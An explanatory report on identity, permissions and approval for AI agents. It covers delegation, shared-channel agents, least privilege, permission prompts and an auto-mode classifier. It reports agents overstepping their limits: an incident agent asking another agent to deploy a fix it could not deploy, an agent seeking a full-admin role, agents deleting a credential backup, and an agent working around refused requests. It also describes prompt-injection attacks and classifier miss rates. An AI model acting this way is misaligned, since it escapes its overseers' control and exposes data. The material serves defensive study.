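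An organisation can capture an employee's intent more closely by recording her approval of a specific action. In the dashboard example, the assistant shows the employee the exact request it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the single action she has allowed. Any change to the request needs a new confirmation. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express permission for one action on one resource.

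The confirmation has to come from the person because, as the article points out, the record is worthless if the agent can approve its own requests. The article suggests a passkey or a biometric check for riskier requests. Confirming each request works when an agent needs to see one dashboard, but a coding agent may take dozens of actions to fix one bug. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" by reflex, and a log of reflexive approvals is weak evidence of what anyone intended.

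Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user signs a record of the original instruction and later approves a specific basket of goods. For tasks approved in advance, the agent can complete the purchase itself if the purchase meets the signed conditions exactly. Software can check a price or a product against a written condition, but it has much less to check when a coding tool is asked to find out why a search fails.

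Governments face a similar problem when agents fill in forms for citizens. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November 2026 webinar at which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank rated the existing infrastructure for such services. She rated it strong at identifying the person who approves an action and partial at establishing whom the agent acts for. She listed the means of confirming that a specific action is within the agent's authority as still "to be built". Her ratings concern national ID systems, which were built for other purposes, but these three tasks have the same order of difficulty in Ruth's company.

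### Meta's incident and the person who made the change

Better delegation records would probably have made little difference in the March 2026 incident at Meta. An engineer's agent posted a wrong answer on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to colleagues. ITPro, citing The Information, reports that the exposure lasted more than two hours, while Futurism gives a slightly shorter time. Meta said the agent had only answered a question.

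That reply is right about the permissions involved. The employee's name would accurately appear in a log of the change that exposed the data. A delegation token would not have added the agent's name, because the agent never requested access to the system that the employee changed. An investigator would have had to read the forum to connect the agent to the change.

According to Meta, the employee already knew the answer came from a bot, so naming the agent on the post would not have prevented the incident. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "didn’t need privileged access to cause a breach" because a person trusted its output.

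Meta's reply doesn't settle whether the agent should have been able to post at all. The engineer had wanted an analysis, and publishing the answer went beyond that. Published reports don't specify which account the agent used, but if it used his, there were no grounds for the forum's access check to block the post, just as there were no grounds to block Ruth's agent from the payment logs.

The change at Meta also shows how quickly permission records can become wrong. One mistaken change opened data to many engineers at once, whereas Ruth's old membership had gone unnoticed for months. An annual review of group membership would have missed the Meta change, but an alert whenever a change gives many more people access to user data might have shortened the exposure.

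### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems from commercial products, is working on guidance for these problems. The work began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes software development and deployment as one of three possible demonstration subjects. Its questions to the public include how to tie an agent's identity to a person's, how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

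More than 600 organisations and individuals replied. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's identity programme, said most of the emails had dozens of pages of attachments, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to extend existing standards to cover agents than to create new ones. Galluzzo also said that standards are normally much more mature when NIST starts this kind of work. The original plan covered only agents inside organisations, but the project now includes those that consumers use.

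On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post by Booth and colleagues at NIST and MITRE. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever started it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a person should become involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also call for a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter. A log on Ruth's laptop would not meet this requirement if her agent could edit any file she could.

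The tenets are a starting point for design, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet meet all of them. It plans demonstrations for companies and consumers, followed by a practice guide with example systems and instructions for building them. As of November 2026, none of these demonstrations had appeared. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the notice for a talk on 10 November, still called the project "planned". The project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, gives its status as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI.)

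Companies can do part of the work before the guide exists. South considers current OAuth standards adequate when an agent works within one organisation while its user is present, as in Ruth's session. South considers them less adequate when an agent continues for days after its user has logged off, or when its work crosses into another company's systems. NIST says that organisations can already issue short-lived tokens with a narrow scope. To use one for Ruth's agent, her company would first have to decide which resources the token should cover.

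## Whose permissions should apply when a tool serves several people?

If an agent works for only one employee, its token should never give it access to anything that employee isn't allowed to open. But many companies also run agents that serve everyone, such as an assistant that answers questions about the company's code. These agents often log in with a service account, and an administrator has to give that account enough access to answer anybody's question.

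*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes how employees can use a shared agent to get around their own access limits. In Goel's scenario, an agent that helps developers across an organisation holds credentials for the organisation's proprietary source code. A developer who isn't allowed to open a certain repository asks the agent to fetch something from it. The code host checks the agent's account, which has access, and the agent passes the contents to the developer.

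The agent is a confused deputy here, although the developer doesn't have to trick it and may not know that the code is restricted. Stolen logins also become more valuable, because a thief who takes over one developer's account can ask the agent for everything it can read. Goel presents this as an illustration, not a report of an incident.

### The overlap of three permissions

The identity company Okta gives a rule for such cases. According to Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), an agent's effective permission should be the intersection of what the agent may do, what the user may do and what the resource allows:

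effective permission = agent ∩ user ∩ resource

The symbol ∩ means that an action is allowed only if it is in all three sets. The agent's set keeps a coding assistant out of the payroll system even when the head of payroll is using it. The user's set keeps a developer from using the agent's wider access. The resource's set covers limits that apply to everyone, such as a connector that can't delete repositories.

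Okta tested what happens when the user's set of permissions is missing. It built an MCP server for salary data with three permissions: read your own salary, read everyone's, and change anyone's. Charlie, a fictional engineer, was allowed to read only his own. Okta first registered the agent as an ordinary service application that exchanged tokens on the user's behalf. When the agent requested all three permissions while working for Charlie, the authorisation server granted them. Okta then gave the agent its own identity and used a newer method, Cross-App Access, and the server refused the same request. A fictional finance chief entitled to all three permissions received them under both setups.

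The token that let Charlie's agent change salaries still listed Charlie as its subject. A token can identify the person an agent is acting for without limiting the agent to that person's permissions, so a company has to check that it does both.

Cross-App Access refused Charlie's whole request, including the part that covered his own salary. An agent that requests too much may have to make a narrower request before it can do anything. Okta sells Cross-App Access, which did well in the test, and configured both versions, so the result shows only that a carelessly configured service application can ignore the user's permissions. Goel also recommends tokens limited to the user's permissions, but warns that they need extra infrastructure and can complicate work if their scope is narrow.

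### When other people can read the answer

An answer posted in a chat channel reaches everyone in the channel, but the intersection rule considers only the person who asked. In *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, Kolhe (2026) retells an example from the OpenID Foundation. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a Slack channel, where it uses the officer's login. A junior analyst asks it about the quarter's compensation budget. The agent opens salary schedules that the officer is allowed to read and posts a reply that reveals the chief executive's pay to the whole channel.

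Checking the analyst's permissions would have prevented this. But if the officer had asked the same question in the channel, the checks on the agent, the user and the resource would all have passed, and the analyst would still have read the answer.

To close this gap, the rule has to include everyone who can read the answer. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue for this in a Microsoft position paper, *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They say the system should check that every participant may open a document before it reaches the model. Participants include everyone who will receive the reply to an email or who can read a shared document.

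They want the check to happen before the model sees the material because a leak can be hard to spot afterwards. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting and hides an instruction in the message. It tells her assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply proposing 7 May. Alice reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and sends it. A filter that looks for financial figures would probably pass the reply too. If the system had checked Bob's permissions first, it would have left out the revenue document without anyone having to notice the hidden instruction.

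Bhatt and colleagues would let Alice consent to the use of a document that Bob may not open. To consent meaningfully, she would have to be shown which document the assistant was going to use, since the draft itself did not reveal it. She may also lack the authority to consent. In their research survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out that access to a document need not include authority to transmit it. For example, a developer might be allowed to read a partner company's code but be forbidden by contract to share it.

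### Ana, Ben and 400 repositories

Suppose a company's agent can read 400 repositories. Ana may open 40 of them and Ben 25, including 10 that both may open. No other rule blocks the agent from any repository. The table shows how many repositories the agent could draw on when Ana asks a question.

| Whose permissions count | Ana asks alone | Ana asks in a channel with Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's | 400, including 360 that Ana may not open | 400, including 360 that Ana may not open and 375 that Ben may not |
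| The agent's and Ana's | 40 | 40, including 30 that Ben may not open |
| The agent's and every reader's | 40 | 10 |

If the agent checks every reader's permissions, Ana loses nothing when she asks alone. When she asks in the channel with Ben, the agent can't use 30 of her 40 repositories. If her questions were spread evenly over the 40, three-quarters of those the agent could answer in private would go unanswered in the channel.

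In practice, the strict rule probably blocks less than this, because people who share a channel tend to discuss code they can all open. Suppose Ana asks 20 questions there in a week. Fifteen concern only the common repositories, three concern only the 30 closed to Ben, and two concern both. The strict rule gives her 15 full answers, two partial answers and three refusals. A rule that checks only Ana's permissions answers all 20 questions, but five of the answers show Ben information from code he isn't allowed to open.

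The partial answers may do more harm than the refusals. If a bug starts in one of the 30 repositories and shows up in a shared one, an agent that can see only the shared code may blame the wrong function. It could warn Ana that its answer is incomplete, but a warning in the channel would also reveal to Ben that restricted code exists. *Harness-MU* (2026), a proposed control system for agents with several users, has the model decline without naming anyone else who has access. That protects the secret, but Ana doesn't learn that she could get a full answer by asking privately. A message visible only to her would solve this.

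The strict rule is much more restrictive in larger channels. If a product manager who may not open any repositories joins Ana and Ben, the number of repositories that everyone in the channel can open falls from 10 to zero. An administrator could give the manager read access to the 10 common repositories, but the manager would then have that access outside the channel too. The rule also works poorly when people join later, because someone who enters the channel next month may be able to scroll back to an answer that the agent wrote when only Ana and Ben could read it.

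### Permissions that belong to the channel

Anthropic uses a different arrangement for Claude Tag, an agent that teams share in Slack. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the agent has its own accounts and that an administrator decides what it can reach in each channel. By default, anyone in the channel can use all of that access. The article says that a member without direct access to a repository can ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow this, a possibility Goel lists as a risk.

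Anthropic gives two main reasons for assigning an agent its own accounts. The agent may keep working long after the person who asked has logged off, and several people may direct one task. In its example, three engineers and a product manager are debugging together in a channel, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones. If the agent were limited to what everyone in the channel may access, the manager's presence might stop it from discussing the code at all. Separate accounts also keep the agent out of members' private documents, and an administrator can end its access everywhere by revoking one identity.

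The company also reports that, in its own use, Claude becomes more valuable with each system it can reach, and that the teams that benefit most grant broad access from the start. It publishes no measurements to support this. In the same article, it advises new customers to start with a few channels and read the audit trail before extending access.

An administrator can approximate the strict rule by limiting what the agent can reach in a channel. Anthropic suggests setting this limit to suit the "least-privileged member". This works if each person's permissions contain the next person's, but often they don't. Ben has access to fewer repositories than Ana, but limiting the channel to his 25 would expose 15 that Ana isn't allowed to open. The administrator would have to limit the channel to the 10 they share and update the list whenever someone joined or changed jobs.

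By December 2026, Anthropic had added a way for members to use their own connectors in a channel. If a member agrees, Claude can handle their request with their permissions, but it cannot use their connectors for anyone else's requests. The whole channel still sees the result. The member can choose to review every result before it is shared, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. Anthropic warns that this check does not account for whether the other members have the same access. Anthropic's published examples of sensitive content include credentials and medical information but not source code, though a company can add topics.

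In June, Anthropic said it also planned a check that would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the asking user's permissions allowed it. This would stop Ana from reaching the 360 repositories that are closed to her, but, as described, it would not stop Ben from reading an answer based on the 30 she can open.

### Proposals for shared agents

A company that wants to apply the strict rule has no common standard to follow. South wrote for the OpenID Foundation in October 2025 that "No popular protocol exists to support shared agents." OAuth and the login standard OpenID Connect are designed for one person authorising one application. South advises companies to keep an agent's permissions consistent with those of the people who will receive its output, but these standards include no ready way to work out which permissions those people share.

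In April 2026, Kolhe proposed a design in which an authorisation system looks up everyone in the channel before the agent searches, and works out what they can all open. It then gives the agent a token limited to that overlap, so the agent never fetches the chief executive's salary, for example, unless everyone in the channel is allowed to see it. Kolhe leads product strategy for AI agents at Okta, which would benefit from selling such a system.

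The article supports the proposal with four serious vulnerabilities from 2025 that let outsiders extract data or impersonate users in products from Anthropic, Microsoft, ServiceNow and Salesforce. These cases show that checking one person's permissions is not enough, but not how often colleagues see data they shouldn't in an ordinary channel. Kolhe acknowledges that the calculation gives wrong answers when the permission records are wrong. If Ruth's company had used this design, it would have treated her forgotten access to the payment logs as genuine.

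*Harness-MU* adds a check on outgoing replies. Fixed rules decide who may have a resource, and a program then scans each reply for protected text and replaces any reply that contains it. This kind of scan can catch a key copied into an answer, but it would miss a private algorithm explained in different words or the $7 million in "7 May".

Another option is to tell the model who may see what and let it decide what to disclose. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on tasks with several simulated users. In one task, the model had to share confidential information, such as a salary database, only with authorised users, while some of the others falsely claimed to have permission. The models disclosed more as the conversations grew longer. Yang and colleagues link such failures to training, because models normally learn from conversations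 with one user. The interfaces in the test also had no separate role for each person, so everyone's messages reached the model as labelled text from a single user.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a finding by Mireshghallah and colleagues that models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tests in which they summarised meetings between several people. They did so even when the prompt included explicit privacy instructions. Newer models may do better, but a company would still be relying on the model not to reveal information that the company could have withheld from it.

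### A search index can filter, but a trained model can't

Withholding material is fairly easy when an assistant finds it through a search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches an index of the company's files and puts the best matches into the model's prompt. Each index entry can list who may open the file. When Ana asks alone, the search skips the 360 repositories she can't open, and when Ben is present, it uses only the 10 they can both open. If Ana loses access to a repository and someone updates the list, the next search can leave that repository out.

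Companies can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on their own material. A model fine-tuned on internal code may learn the company's libraries and habits and need less material in each prompt. But training stores what the model learns in its weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. The weights have no labels showing which repository influenced them, so a filter can't remove a particular repository's influence when Ben asks a question.

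Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if she may open every document in its training data. If the company trained a model on all 400 repositories, neither Ana nor Ben could use it. To build a model they could both use, the company could train it on only the 10 repositories that both may open.

This forces a choice between training on more documents and serving more people. One way to choose, which Bhatt and colleagues discuss, is to pick the model that covers the most pairs of people and documents. A model for Ana alone would cover 40 pairs, one for Ben alone 25, and one for both 20, so the method would pick the model that only Ana can use. In a larger company, a model for a team of 30 people who share 12 repositories would cover 360 pairs, more than any of these three.

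Finding the best combination exactly can take too long in a large company, so the researchers use a shortcut that tries the groups already named on documents' access lists. Microsoft offers an early version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, its product for fine-tuning models on a customer's data. The researchers leave changes in access after training for future work. If Ana then lost access to one repository, the company would have to withdraw the model from her or retrain it without that repository.

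### How much a model gives away

A rule this strict makes sense only if trained models do reveal what they learned. Bhatt and colleagues cite several studies in which language models reproduced training text word for word, and report that larger models memorise more. They add that a model can also disclose a confidential policy by paraphrasing it. A coding tool might complete a function with the address of an internal server or a formula from a restricted project.

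But the paper gives no rate for internal source code, so a company can't use it to estimate how much of a restricted repository Ben could recover. The usual defences reduce the risk without removing it. Deleting duplicates from the training data makes memorisation less likely. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any single training example, but a confidential project may span hundreds of related files.

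Some researchers have tried to build permissions into the model. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to answer according to the user's role. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticises this work for using small, simplified datasets. Dividing the model into restricted and unrestricted parts is also difficult because, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), knowledge meant for one group is nearly impossible to separate from the model's general abilities without making the model worse.

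In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) change a model's internal activations while it writes an answer, without changing its weights. They gave two small models the same questions under different permissions and compared each model's activations. The differences followed a few consistent patterns. In one model, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80% of the variation. The researchers then trained a small set of adjustments for each permission level to push the model towards the answer that level allows.

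In the tests, between 0% and 2.5% of answers disclosed restricted information. The tests used documents from a medical system, with four job roles and four levels of access for each. A company with 400 repositories could have a different combination of permissions for almost every developer. The questions also came with passages for the model to read, so the results provide little evidence about whether the method could hide code that a model had memorised. A search that checks permissions can leave out restricted passages without this method.

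### An agent that asked another agent for help

An agent may receive a request from another agent rather than from a person. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes such a case in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. When a fault in Anthropic's systems triggers an alert, an agent reads the logs, looks for the cause and sometimes writes a fix. Its three permissions are to create documents, post in company channels and read production logs. Anthropic deliberately did not give it permission to deploy a fix.

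After Anthropic upgraded the model, the agent sent a Slack message asking another Claude instance, which could write code, to push the fix. Nobody had told it to do this. A human review stopped the change, as Anthropic had intended. The agent had used only its own permissions, but its permission to post messages let it try to use the other agent's permission to change code.

Clinton concludes that an agent's limits must account for the other agents it can reach. He writes that Anthropic learned to limit access and actions rather than rely on a model's instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. He doesn't name any specific technical change that resulted. Anthropic still allows its agents to message one another, and they now routinely do so over Slack. It records every message between agents in its central security log, along with their other actions, and raises alerts when an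 agent behaves unexpectedly.

Those messages can also carry confidential material to an agent that should not have it. *AgentLeak* (2026), a test of systems in which several agents work together, found privacy violations in 68.8% of messages between agents, compared with 27.2% of final outputs. The tests covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A company that checked only the answers its employees saw would have missed many of the leaks.

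In Anthropic's case, the intersection rule would treat the first agent as the user. That agent could not push code, so the second agent would have had to refuse. But a company might want the second agent to prepare the fix and let a person decide whether to release it, and the rule would block that request too. An employee who can't change a program can still report a bug to someone who can. To let agents do the same, the company has to allow one agent to propose a change without treating the proposal as permission to make it.

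## How much access does the work need, and can people judge it?

Anthropic could deny its incident agent permission to deploy fixes because it knew in advance what the agent was for. A coding agent's job changes with every request, and work may begin before the developer or the agent knows which files, commands and systems it will need.

### The case for broad access

Suppose the rounding function in the invoicing program comes from a library that has its own repository and is also used by four other programs. The agent learns this only by reading the invoicing code and following a function call. If it can't open the library, it may stop, or it may add a correction to the invoicing program, which makes the tests pass there but leaves the other four programs wrong. A blocked command can also end the work early, for instance when the tests need a package that the agent isn't allowed to download.

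*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are valuable because they work flexibly, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. Developers who do this avoid later interruptions and don't have to predict what the agent will need.

This is a good argument for letting an agent gain access during a task, but a weaker one for giving it everything at the start, because the agent could begin with the invoicing repository and request the library when it finds the call. Somebody would then have to judge each request, though, and the work would wait until they did.

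### Task success under tighter limits

There is little evidence on how much an agent's success depends on its access. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Accomplish AI, measured part of this effect. It tested 12 models on the same 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction, with three attempts at each task. At the first level, the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted network access and permission to write anywhere. The second level removed only the administrator rights. The third also restricted network access to a fixed list of addresses and allowed writing only to a few folders. The operating system enforced the limits, and the agents learned of them only when something failed.

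Under the strictest level, all 12 succeeded less often, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and cost 16% to 167% more to run. The table shows two of the models, each in its maker's own coding agent.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success with no limits | 71.9% | 82.0% |
| Success without administrator rights | 56.6% | 73.0% |
| Success with all the limits | 53.9% | 74.9% |
| Cost of the 89 tasks with no limits | $13.28 | $46.20 |
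| Cost of the 89 tasks with all the limits | $15.41 | $123.49 |

Grok 4.5 kept most of its success but at a much higher cost. Luna's success fell by 18 points, 15.3 of them when it lost administrator rights and before the network was restricted. Grok's small recovery at the strictest level may be chance, since there were only three attempts per task and no reported margins of error.

In most of the extra failures, the agent ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A developer whose agent lacks some access may therefore get a bad fix instead of a message explaining what the agent couldn't reach. An agent told at the start what it can't access might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

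Part of the loss was unavoidable, because seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest policy forbids. These tasks counted as failures and could account for up to 7.9 points of any model's loss. The automatic graders also rejected some valid solutions, so the published losses are slightly too high. On one task, correcting the grader raised success under the strictest policy from zero to 80.6%.

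The experiment restricted where agents could write, but it didn't limit how much they could read or vary the number of repositories or connectors. So it can't show how often the invoicing agent would fail without the thirty other repositories on the developer's disk. Anthropic's claim that broad access helps teams most is about access to many repositories and connectors, but no measurements support it.

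### When there is more than one minimum

Least privilege assumes that each job has one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the invoicing agent needs to know which version of the program a customer is using. It could read the build pipeline's release log or the production server's settings. Either permission would be enough, and neither includes the other, so the principle doesn't determine which to grant. Someone has to judge which permission could do more damage if misused.

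*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish and found more than one minimum for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft 365. The alternative minima always allowed different operations. Ranking permissions by severity often doesn't settle the choice between them. For example, Microsoft's scale gives the same level to one grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where a program can request an operation) and another that reaches 11.

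An organisation can also narrow a single permission in several ways. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes limits on which tools the agent can see, whether it can use them when the current step doesn't need them, what a tool may act on, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a helper agent inherits. A company might allow searches through the issue-tracker connector only while the agent is diagnosing a bug, only in the invoicing project, and with customers' names removed. But each extra rule can block something the agent needs. The paper recommends judging such limits by wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

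### Asking the agent what it needs

A model could save the developer this work by reading the task and proposing the limits. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* introduced AuthBench to test this on 120 realistic command-line tasks. Before the work starts, the model writes a policy stating which files the agent may read, change or execute. The benchmark compares the policy with human-reviewed permissions and runs programs to check whether the task still works and whether an attack succeeds.

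According to the summary in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), even leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't. For the rounding bug, such a model would block the test data and allow the payment provider's key. Telling it to be stricter wouldn't be enough, because it might block more of the access the task needs as well as more of the access it doesn't.

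Anthropic reports an error of the second kind in its own work. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. A separate check stopped the attempt.

Models also have to guess which actions are off-limits, because users rarely list them, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out. In its example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup of credentials. Only the rubbish should go, but three of the four coding agents in the example also deleted the backup. A person might have made the same mistake, since "old" files look like obvious candidates for tidying.

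### Removing one permission at a time

Running the task with less access can show whether a permission was necessary. In *Aletheia*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this idea to check the instruction files that many repositories contain for coding agents. These files explain a project's conventions and build commands, but an attacker who can edit one can use it to tell the agent to read credentials or upload data.

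In their example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function. The instruction file adds that the agent must first upload an archive to another machine. Aletheia tests the file as follows:

1. A language model turns the file's requests into separate permissions. Here there are three: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the other machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox with all three permissions.
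3. Aletheia restores the project and runs the task again with one permission removed. The agent still sees the instruction to upload. This is repeated for each permission.
4. If the renamed function passes the same tests both times, the task didn't need the missing permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

Before drawing a conclusion, Aletheia checks that the agent really had less access. Removing permission to read the archive changes nothing if another permission covers the whole folder.

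Aletheia flagged all 314 files containing attacks and 3 of 85 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. At those rates, a company that tested 400 harmless files, one from each of 400 repositories, would pay about $88 and get about 14 false alarms.

The test was probably easy. It paired every file with the same renaming task and used only one model, GPT-5.5. Renaming a function needs hardly any access, so a request to read credentials or upload files is clearly unnecessary. An attack would be harder to spot in a task that involves logging in to a server. Aletheia also can't detect a file that tells the agent to misuse access the task does need, for example by weakening a security check in the code it is editing.

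The results don't establish a minimum set of permissions, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. An agent with two editing tools can work without either one, but it needs at least one of them. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason. The method also needs tests written beforehand. A company could use it for a recurring job, such as the nightly library upgrades, but it would help less with an undiagnosed bug.

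### Approving one action at a time

If nobody can specify the access in advance, the agent can ask for it during the task. A per-action prompt shows the developer a command and waits for her to allow or refuse it. In principle, she can compare the command with what she wanted.

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Users aren't necessarily being careless, because most of the requests may be harmless. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, so they evidently read the plans, although many rejections may be about the software's design rather than its safety.

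A better test of attention is whether people notice a dangerous request. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers did not know what it measured. In each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

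The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers may be more careful with real projects. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic published the study to support replacing prompts as the default. Even so, prompts would look like a dependable safeguard only if the result were wrong by a large factor.

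### Approving in advance

A standing approval spares the developer from answering the same question again. It suits a command with a narrow and predictable effect, such as running a code formatter. But the approval outlasts the task she gave it for, and Apiiro found that saved rules can also store passwords.

Many developers approve far more than a formatter. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programming-language interpreters such as Python. Allowing Python is nearly the same as allowing any shell command, because a Python program can delete files, open network connections and start other programs. A developer who allows Python so that the agent can run her tests has approved almost anything her account can do.

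The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. The growth shows that developers wanted fewer interruptions, but not that they had considered what the rules allow.

### Approval by a classifier

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions and sorts them into allowed and blocked. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the mode as a preview in March.

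Most actions never reach the classifier. File reads and searches go ahead automatically. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them through version control. The classifier checks other actions, including shell commands, web requests and connector use. Auto mode also ignores standing approvals broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as those for Python.

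The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain planted instructions. But with both removed, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job by its number, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

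A quick first filter errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the action more carefully and makes the final decision. Anthropic tested both stages on employees' real actions, on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
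|---|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode much less disruptive but lets more unwanted actions through. The 17% is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to overwrite the branch's history. The classifier has the same difficulty as the developer and the agent, because such a short instruction doesn't settle what the user has authorised.

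When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way or asks the user to approve the action. A false alarm usually means one more attempt. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual prompts. Anthropic says auto mode is better than no checks but arguably worse than carefully reviewing every action, and does not recommend it as a substitute for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

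Claude Code still used manual prompts by default when Anthropic published those error rates. Auto mode has since become the default, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many users therefore now see a request mainly when the classifier has blocked something.

### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic also ran the dangerous commands from the tester study through auto mode, whose classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89.0%. The classifier stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. Adding the testers' review would have raised the share of blocked commands to only 89.6%.

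Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated 6.3% of the manually approved sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because nobody assigned users to a mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Tests by outsiders have found that automated checks miss some harmful or excessive actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic worked with, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a stress test by Ji and colleagues in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too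 far when the request was deliberately ambiguous.

The main benefit of auto mode for users is fewer interruptions. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but they may have been heavier users already, so the mode may account for only part of that difference.

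### What practitioners report

Anthropic's figures show how often people click "allow" but contain little about their reasons. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, most of them at large companies, between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns appeared more widely, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

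Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while about a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another stopped reading requests when a deadline was three hours away.

Respondents did try to focus their attention where it mattered. About three-quarters looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% looked more closely at unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only actions.

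That preference makes sense if the worry is damage to files, but reading can also cause harm. An agent encounters planted instructions by reading them, and the assistant in NordLayer's incident sent production passwords to an outside service just by reading a configuration file. In the survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Yet Claude Code doesn't require approval to read files, so a developer who holds this view may never see a prompt where they could refuse.

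Interviewees also described agents that did too much while staying within their permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. Another said that after they refused several of an agent's requests, it continued with a different approach, and they couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure, so a tool shouldn't treat them as a lasting preference. This is a reason to be wary of products that learn what to allow from a developer's past approvals.

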